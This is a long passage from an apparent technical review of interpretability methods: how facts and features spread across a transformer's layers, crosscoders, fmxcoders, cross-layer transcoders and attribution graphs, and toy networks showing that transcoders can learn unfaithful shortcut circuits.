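The experts for a given fact were spread fairly evenly over the layers, with slightly more in layers 26 to 40 of GLM. The search left out the first and last few layers, so this result covers only the middle of each model. This spread is hard to reconcile with storing a fact in one layer, but it fits the earlier conjecture that many middle layers contribute to recall. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged each expert's use over every token in the question and answer, so the experts may support retrieval without storing the fact.

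The method can only examine facts that a model recalls inconsistently. Disabling experts was much less effective for questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the facts behind these questions may be more robust. If so, the method would miss the facts that the model stores most redundantly.

### Reading, needing and steering

The claim that a layer is responsible for a fact or behaviour can mean that a researcher can read the information there, that the output depends on what the layer adds, or that editing the residual stream there changes the output. A layer can meet some of these criteria and not others because the residual stream carries information past layers that do not use it. Suppose layer 3 writes a name into the stream and layer 20 uses it to produce the answer. A probe can read the name at layer 10, but removing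 layer 10's output does not affect the answer. Replacing the name in the stream at layer 10 changes the answer because layer 20 receives the replacement.

In Laya, a probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onwards. But blocking the markers from reading names in layers 0 to 7 changed how often the model followed the name by at most 0.6 percentage points. Khan and colleagues also copied marker activations from a run with the original names into a run with misplaced names. Copying them before layer 13 recovered less than 5% of the advantage the correct option had lost, because the markers read the misplaced names again in later layers. Copying them at layer 16 recovered 70% to 90%, depending on the question type.

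Changing Laya's weights gave a different result again. Khan and colleagues had trained another version partly on misplaced names, which taught it to follow descriptions. They copied half of its layers at a time into the version that followed names, then tested the result on two types of question that they had not used to select components. Copying layers 0 to 13 reduced name-following from 75.0% to 35.0%, and copying layers 14 to 27 reduced it to 35.6%. The first half worked about as well as the second, although the markers did the relevant reading in the second. In another pair of models, copying the first half reduced the rate from 66.9% to only 58.1%, while copying the second half reduced it to 48.1%.

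Agarwal and colleagues found similar disagreements in the sign-error models. They used the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to find where the wrong sign's lead was largest. In Phi, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 97% of determinant errors and all integration errors, the most consistent location in any of the five models. To steer the sign, they subtracted three times the sign component in two late layers. This changed only 6 of 173 wrongly written minus signs in Phi's determinants, partly because the minus signs' leads were so large.

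Mistral showed the opposite combination. Removing the sign component from five layers had almost no effect on the average lead, but subtracting three times that component in three late layers changed 69 of 91 wrong minus signs in integration problems. Subtracting more than the layers wrote pushes the stream towards plus, so it can change the sign even if the model does not depend on their contribution. The push also changed 42 of 53 correct plus signs in Mistral's determinants. In Llama's integration problems, it changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs and all 24 correct ones, so it acted on minus signs whether or not they were wrong.

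A component can also be necessary without being a useful place to steer. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried making the router favour the experts whose removal had made correct answers wrong, but this did not help the models answer in more languages. They suggest that the experts still lacked the features that retrieval needs from earlier layers.

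## Features computed by several layers together

In Llama 3.3 70B, several late MLP layers each increase the lead of the same wrong sign. They could be strengthening a result that an earlier layer already computed, or each could be supplying part of a result that no layer computes alone. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't distinguish these cases because it receives only one layer's activations, with no information about which layers contributed to them or what later layers will add.

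A feature can extend over several layers in three ways. A persistent feature is complete after one layer and stays in the residual stream. An amplified feature is recognisable after one layer, but later layers detect it and write more of it. In cross-layer superposition, several layers each write a partial result, using neurons that also contribute to other features. The feature exists only as the sum of those partial results.

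When features persist across layers, the main problem is duplication. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two features are present in five consecutive layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would list these three features as 13, and most of the connections would only link a feature to its own copy in the next layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to build multi-layer dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models by joining SAEs from separate layers, but the dictionaries contained redundant features that represented nearly the same concept in different layers.

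Cross-layer superposition would be a more serious problem, because a dictionary trained partway through the computation would capture only an unfinished result. Lindsey and colleagues argue that it could arise naturally in a transformer. Consecutive layers read from the same residual stream and add to it, so they resemble parallel branches, except that earlier layers can also influence later ones. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could spread one step over several layers.

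### Spreading one computation over every MLP

A small logical task shows how this could work. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that receive m inputs, each either 0 or 1, and must work out for every pair whether both inputs are 1. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs, it takes 4,950 neurons.

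If only a few inputs are 1 at a time, the network can share neurons between pairs. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that it responds whenever at least two inputs in its subset are 1. The average of all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair then indicates whether both are 1. Other inputs will activate some of these neurons, but rarely many at once. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows roughly as m². The proof is asymptotic, so it guarantees fewer neurons than pairs only for very large m.

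These neurons don't have to be in the same layer. Suppose a designer reserves one part of a network's residual stream for the inputs and a perpendicular part for the answers, then assigns each neuron to an MLP layer at random. Every neuron reads only from the input part and writes only to the answer part, so no neuron affects another's input. After the last layer, the stream contains the same answers as if all the neurons had been in one wide MLP.

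The partial answers at intermediate layers can be misleading. Suppose four neurons, one in each of four layers, are all connected to inputs 1 and 2. The neuron in layer 1 is also connected to input 3, the one in layer 2 to input 4, the one in layer 3 to input 5, and the one in layer 4 to input 6. Each neuron adds a quarter of its activation to the direction that represents "inputs 1 and 2 are both active". The table shows the total along that direction.

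| Active inputs | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After layer 4, any threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives the right answer. After layer 2, the total is 0.5 both when inputs 1 and 2 are active and when inputs 1, 3 and 4 are, so no threshold can separate the two cases. An SAE trained at that point could still find the inputs, but not the answer, because the network has only half computed it. No single neuron represents the answer either. The neuron in layer 1, for instance, responds equally to any two of inputs 1, 2 and 3.

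Trained networks can also spread computations over layers, at least when they have fewer neurons than functions to compute. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network to compute a function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers. It then split the network's weights into components that could each include weights from both layers. Most components corresponded to the computation for one input and used neurons in both MLPs. Some covered two inputs, which was more common than in a similar network with a single MLP. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) got similar results with a method that needs less compute and extended them to three layers of 17 neurons each. Researchers knew in advance what the components of these networks should look like, which they don't for a language model.

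### One dictionary for many layers

To look for such features in a language model, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once. If aₗ is the activation vector in layer l, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths for all the layers together:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

It then reconstructs each layer's activations from that list:

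âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Eₗ and Dₗ are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer l, and b and cₗ are constant vectors. A feature therefore has one strength for each token but can point in a different direction in every layer. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

where dᵢₗ is the direction that feature i writes in layer l. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features in proportion to the total length of their directions.

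The penalty adds up those lengths layer by layer, so a feature that spans several layers is penalised in full for each one. Per unit of strength, a feature with a direction of length 1 in one layer has a penalty of 1, and one with directions of length 1 in two layers has a penalty of 2. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into a single vector, it would be √2, or about 1.41, and training would favour features that cover many layers. Adding the lengths also makes the loss comparable to the combined loss of separate SAEs.

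Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure. However, each crosscoder feature needs weights for all 18 layers, so training it takes a lot of computation. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model with a given error, because it counted a shared feature only once.

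Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many remained substantial across most of the model. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, without levelling off.

The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they often drifted considerably even while a feature remained strong. Persistence alone doesn't easily explain this drift, because a vector that stays in the stream keeps its direction. Another crosscoder, trained on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output, suggested one reason. Features that appeared in both places pointed in only weakly related directions, as if the MLP had copied each feature and changed only its direction.

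The gradual build-up of features is consistent with several layers computing a feature jointly, but it would look the same if one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore did not treat it as proof of cross-layer superposition, and said that analysing the circuits involved would be the best way to distinguish the two cases.

McDougall and colleagues released crosscoders for every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each covering four layers. A feature in these crosscoders reads from a single layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, which prevents the error of using later activations to explain earlier ones. This restriction also means that a feature computed jointly by several layers would show up only at a layer where their contributions had already been added together.

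### Value vectors from two layers

Jermyn and colleagues found what they consider significant evidence that attention representations also extend across layers. They joined the value vectors (the information that heads copy) from all the heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model and trained one SAE on the result. They also trained a separate SAE for each layer. At the same normalised error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined.

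Features that persist in the residual stream could also halve the L0. Suppose 20 features are active in the stream and the heads of both layers read all of them. The separate SAEs would each use 20 features, for a combined L0 of 40, whereas the joint SAE would use 20. The result therefore shows that the two layers' heads carry much of the same information, but not whether they compute anything together. Jermyn and colleagues also chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, and two layers with similar heads may overlap more than most pairs of layers.

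They found a smaller benefit in attention layer outputs. Letting features span several layers lowered the error for a given number of active features and somewhat simplified their diagrams of how features affect one another. They regard this as some evidence that attention outputs also contain cross-layer representations.

### How many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

A crosscoder feature can have long decoder vectors in many layers and still take its strength from only one of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested for this with a measure they call coherence:

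c = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / max(S₁, S₂, …, S_L)

L is the number of layers the crosscoder covers, which was eight in the experiments. If a feature depends on only one layer, c is 1, and if it depends on all of them equally, c is L. For norm coherence, Sₗ is the length of the feature's decoder vector in layer l. For functional coherence, Sₗ is the average proportion by which the feature's strength changes when the researchers set layer l's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input.

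In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence of a standard crosscoder was above 7, but its average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that each feature effectively depends on one or two layers. A feature that depends heavily on one layer and slightly on the other seven could also score 2, so functional coherence is not a literal count of layers. Still, the gap shows that decoder lengths, which Lindsey and colleagues had used to see how features were distributed, are a poor guide to where a feature's strength comes from.

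Demou and colleagues propose two changes, which together make what they call an fmxcoder. The first is to factorise the weights. A standard crosscoder has an independent weight for every combination of feature, layer and position in the activation vector, so nothing connects a feature's weights in one layer to its weights in the next. In an fmxcoder, the encoder weight for position j, feature i and layer l is

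E(j, i, l) = Tr(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each position, feature and layer has one matrix of its own, and the decoder has the same structure. Feature i uses the same matrix Bᵢ in every layer, and only Cₗ changes, so adjusting Bᵢ during training adjusts the feature's weights in all the layers at once. Demou and colleagues chose the matrix sizes to give each fmxcoder about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

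The second change is layer masking. For each token, training sets each layer's activations to zero with 5% probability, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens. A feature that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, which encourages features to draw on several.

They tested the method on four models. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the programming language of a file, they picked the single feature that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows the average F1 scores.

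| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Fmxcoders also had 25% to 50% lower squared reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder. In Gemma 2 2B, however, separate SAEs had a lower error (1.58) than either kind of fmxcoder (2.03 and 2.07).

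Factorisation alone improved F1 the most, by roughly 10 to 30 points, but did not increase functional coherence. Masking roughly doubled coherence but lowered F1 by 4 to 9 points. So the features that best identified a class were generally not the ones that depended on the most layers.

Features with high coherence tended to be more meaningful. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a feature for digits had a functional coherence of 1.0 despite a norm coherence of 5.8. Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to separate meaningful features, which respond to a shared meaning, from those that respond to surface patterns. It classified 3,319 features as meaningful in this fmxcoder and 405 in the standard crosscoder. They note that the distinction is subtle and that GPT-4o-mini's classifications are not always reliable.

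Functional coherence measures what the dictionary depends on, which may differ from how the model computes the feature. If a feature persists through eight layers, a crosscoder can read it from just one of them. In the four-layer toy network, a crosscoder could read the finished answer after layer 4 without using the earlier layers. A low score therefore doesn't rule out cross-layer superposition, and a high score isn't evidence for it, since masking rewards a dictionary for reading the same information from several places. The tests also covered only eight middle layers of each model, with one training run for each version.

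### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a single-layer SAE cannot represent a half-computed feature, the missing part might end up in its reconstruction error. This error can affect the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement through SAE features in Pythia-70M. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, far fewer than the number of neurons needed, but only because the analysis kept the errors as extra parts of the circuit. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

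In 2025, researchers studied these errors in Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". In all but the last two layers, they replaced the errors in the residual stream at the last token with their averages. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with everything replaced by averages. When they restored the original strengths of a few dozen SAE features around layers 18 and 19, with the errors still averaged, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

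The researchers suggested that the errors in earlier layers hold partial results, which later layers complete and the SAEs then represent as features. The totals of 0.25 and 0.5 in the toy network could end up in an SAE's error in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary, complete features that the SAEs failed to learn, and that later layers use them to compute the features in layers 18 and 19. If so, averaging the errors would do just as much damage, and restoring the later features would repair it equally well.

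The original version of the idea also did badly. The researchers had expected that restoring a single layer-18 feature for a plural subject might be enough, but even restoring many features didn't bring back full performance. They tried to train crosscoders to see whether the features formed over several layers, but too many of the crosscoders' features never became active.

### What would prove cross-layer superposition

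Amplification is the hardest alternative to rule out, but path patching could do it. Suppose layers 3 and 4 each add 0.5 to a feature. Path patching could remove layer 3's contribution from layer 4's input while leaving it in the residual stream for later layers. If layer 4 had been amplifying what layer 3 wrote, it would now add nothing and the total would fall to 0.5, whereas the total would stay at 1 if the two layers had been computing their shares in parallel.

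A convincing example would also have to show that no single layer computes the feature. The researcher would need inputs like those in the toy network's table, for which each layer's contribution is ambiguous but the sum isn't. Later components would have to use the sum, so that changing it altered the model's behaviour as predicted. Finally, the neurons involved would have to contribute to other features as well, because otherwise the computation would be spread over several layers but not in superposition.

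Known examples of distributed computation do not meet this standard. One MLP does most of the addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The experts that support a fact in GLM-4.5-Air are spread over many layers, but they might perform successive steps rather than parts of the same step. Crosscoders and fmxcoders can suggest where to look, but they describe activations and do not test how one layer responds to another. In a September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues still considered the crosscoder evidence from 2024 ambiguous. They also found no published limit on how many features several layers could represent jointly, although such limits exist for single layers.

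Splitting up a model's weights might be a more direct test, since the weights determine what each layer does with its input. But in the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, each part belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that covers several layers appears only when a second step groups the parts. They rarely used that step because the parts were usually interpretable without it. Splitting up the weights could also miss such mechanisms. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* favours components that need few independent directions in each weight matrix, and the same computation can need more of them when it is spread over several layers than when it fits in one.

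## Replacing the model with cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to recover the steps from one layer to the next, which crosscoders leave out. It is a sparse model that researchers can run in place of all the original model's MLP layers and trace feature by feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They let features span layers because a model may compute or repeat one feature over several layers.

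### One encoder, many decoders

A CLT feature reads from one layer and can write to many. Let xₗ be the residual stream that MLP layer l reads, and let yₗ be that MLP's output. The strengths of the features in layer l are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

where Eₗ is an encoder matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates yₗ by adding up what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

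ŷₗ = D(1, l)a₁ + D(2, l)a₂ + … + D(l, l)aₗ

Here D(k, l) is the decoder matrix from the features of layer k to the output of MLP l. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has one encoder vector and ten decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 12. A per-layer transcoder has only the final term, D(l, l)aₗ.

Training minimises

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all the MLP layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, where i runs over every feature in every layer, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined into one vector. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh levels off at 1 for large values, the penalty approximately counts the active features.

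The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average, and an error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with this CLT in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

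### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A substitute that changes half of these predictions is too inaccurate to explain individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the error yₗ − ŷₗ from the original run back at every layer and token, and it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from that run.

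The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit exactly. This agreement is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the CLT were untrained. The local replacement model and the original can still respond differently to interventions, and only interventions can show whether they use the same mechanism.

Freezing leaves JumpReLU as the only nonlinear step, so earlier features contribute linearly to a later feature's input. An attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. For two features at the same token position, and leaving out attention and normalisation, the connection from s to t is

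A(s→t) = aₛ · Σₗ (dₛₗ · eₜ)

where eₜ is the encoder vector of t, dₛₗ is the vector that s writes at layer l, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. If s has a strength of 2, and its three relevant decoder vectors have dot products of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 with eₜ, the connection is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Connections between different positions also pass through the OV circuits of the frozen heads. The graph therefore records what a head copied, but not why it attended to that position.

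Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if a feature supplies 0.4 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.5 of the input to a logit, that path contributes 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then prune the connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. They group similar features by hand into what they call supernodes.

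Error terms limit how far back a graph can trace a computation, because the graph does not show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths through the graphs. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But the CLT graph left out an interaction found in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. Ameisen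 and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT misrepresents the original model's mechanism if the same interaction occurs there.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

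The graph included the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both led to features that promote the answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku does reason in two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

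In the most direct test of the middle step, the researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, because the prompt still named Dallas.

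*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the test is partly independent of the CLT, because "Sacramento" is the original model's output. If the CLT had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail when tested on the original model.

The effects on other features are weaker evidence. The researchers intervene by holding the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to agree with the graph, because the intervention uses the same encoder and decoder vectors, so only later effects can disagree. The researchers also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original strength, because setting them to zero changed the output too little.

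They also usually altered whole groups of features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most CLT features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. Over 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

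Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one

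The main objection is that the features that shorten CLT graphs can also remove real steps. *Circuit Tracing* raised this possibility for Copenhagen and Denmark, but the true mechanism there is unknown. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose mechanism the researchers designed.

The network calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

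e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron, which reads these four results and computes the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, both pairs differ, so e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If only one pair differed, i would be ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

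The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and removed the corresponding intermediate results.

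For the example input, a first-layer feature of the first kind could compute

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

which is 1 for this input and 0 for the other fifteen. The two routes to the answer then look like this:

| | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP | Two neurons compute e = 1 and h = 1 | One feature recognises the whole input and writes e = 1 and h = 1 |
| Second MLP | One neuron reads e and h and computes i = 1 | No feature is active, and the first-layer feature's second decoder writes i = 1 |

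The CLT's outputs match the original network's, but it gives the wrong explanation of i. Erasing h between the two layers makes i fall to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 in the original network. The CLT computes i directly from the inputs, so it predicts that i would stay at 1. A per-layer transcoder cannot take this shortcut, because its first-layer features cannot write to the second MLP's output. One trained on the same network learned second-layer features that read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

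### Why training favours the shortcut

Giving a feature a second decoder raises the sparsity penalty much less than activating a second feature. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, and c is 1. Its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76, leaving out the factor λ. Adding another decoder vector of length 1 increases the length of the joined vectors to √2, or 1.41, and the penalty to 0.89. The extra decoder adds 0.13, while activating a similar feature in the second layer would add another 0.76. With a larger c, tanh is already close to its limit, so the extra decoder adds almost nothing. CLTs that just keep the k largest strengths have no penalty on decoder length.

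A shallow lookup table keeps this advantage even though it usually needs more features than a computation in steps, because the penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist. The dictionary must still be large enough to hold the table, which limits the shortcut in bigger problems. If the expression joined ten XORs instead of two, a table with one feature for each input that makes it true would need 1,024 features. The toy network has too few inputs to show whether such shortcuts would often be practical in CLTs for language models.

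The researchers suggested summing the lengths of a feature's decoders, as the crosscoder penalty does, instead of joining the decoders into one vector. In discussion of the result, one researcher reported trying this in CLTs for Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how L0 varied between layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. With summed lengths, the two decoders in the example have a total length of 2 and a penalty of 0.96, so the second decoder still adds only 0.20, while another active feature would add 0.76.

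Another reader proposed testing the toy CLT on unusual inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. For a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original network computes e = 2 and i = 1. The four features that recognise true expressions would all stay at 0 if they had the form given above, so a CLT that relied on them would output 0. This reader thought an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

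The reply was that the test would be interesting, but faithfulness requires more. Suppose one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Both can be correct on every input, but an explanation of one would still be wrong about the other. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A researcher who wants to edit an intermediate step needs to know that the step exists, even if a shortcut that skips it predicts every output of the unedited model.

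### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs for language models take the same shortcut, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in early layers. The researchers tested this in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and per-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the L0 of the first layer was often more than three times that of later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which the researchers also trained jointly, had a similar L0 in every layer, so the difference does not seem to come from the activations.

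They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with an openly available CLT and with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. The prompts included memorised text, sentences written for the experiment and ordinary sentences from the internet. Nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1 when the graphs used the CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly over the layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

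These results fit the objection, but a faithful CLT could produce them too. If a model computes a feature in layer 1 and later layers only amplify it, the CLT should place the feature in layer 1 and let it write to the later layers. That would also concentrate activity and attribution in early layers. Without knowing the true circuit, researchers can't tell from a feature's location whether it replaced an amplification chain or a genuine intermediate step.

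The uneven L0 does not appear in every training run either. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report on attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. In some of its training runs, the number of active features generally increased with depth and dropped only in the last few layers. The Dallas graph is another reason not to assume the collapse always happens, because the CLT for Haiku kept Texas as a separate step.

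A more specific comparison used the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combined features for "sell" and related words with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls.

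The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the CLT graph, which linked the answer mostly to features in the first two layers. On the per-layer account, the model combines general grammar with a memorised phrase, whereas on the CLT account it looks up the phrase. The steering results favour the per-layer account because the verb features also work outside the licence, but steering alone can't prove it.

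### Single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Dropping the cross-layer decoders would remove this particular shortcut but not the wider problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

An ordinary transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these functions. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected p and wrote all three non-zero outputs. The original network has no such mechanism and processes p like any other input.

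The reason is again sparsity. Computing the outputs for p separately takes three active features, while recognising p takes one. The two methods give different outputs when an input changes slightly. If the second number falls from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the second output to 0.9. A feature that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes to all three outputs would lower all of them to 0.9.

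Olah proposes penalising such differences during training. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes with each input, and the added penalty compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. In the toy problem, this removed the feature for p but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a model with superposition, where the Jacobian also contains interference.

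*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the same quantity in layer 22 of the language model Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobians of the MLP and a per-layer transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features whose encoder and decoder closely matched a single neuron. Those features alone gave a similarity of about 0.3, while the rest gave about 0.05. Across transcoders trained from different random starting points, most of the features that reappeared were also copies of neurons.

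Some of those copies are useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched neurons Feucht and colleagues had identified as involved in addition. Ablating these features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features therefore captured real parts of the computation, but an analyst could have found those parts by looking at the neurons.

The evidence on CLTs is thinner. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on their cross-layer decoders resembled individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers really compute together need not resemble any one neuron, so the correlation can't distinguish a successful CLT from a misleading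 one.

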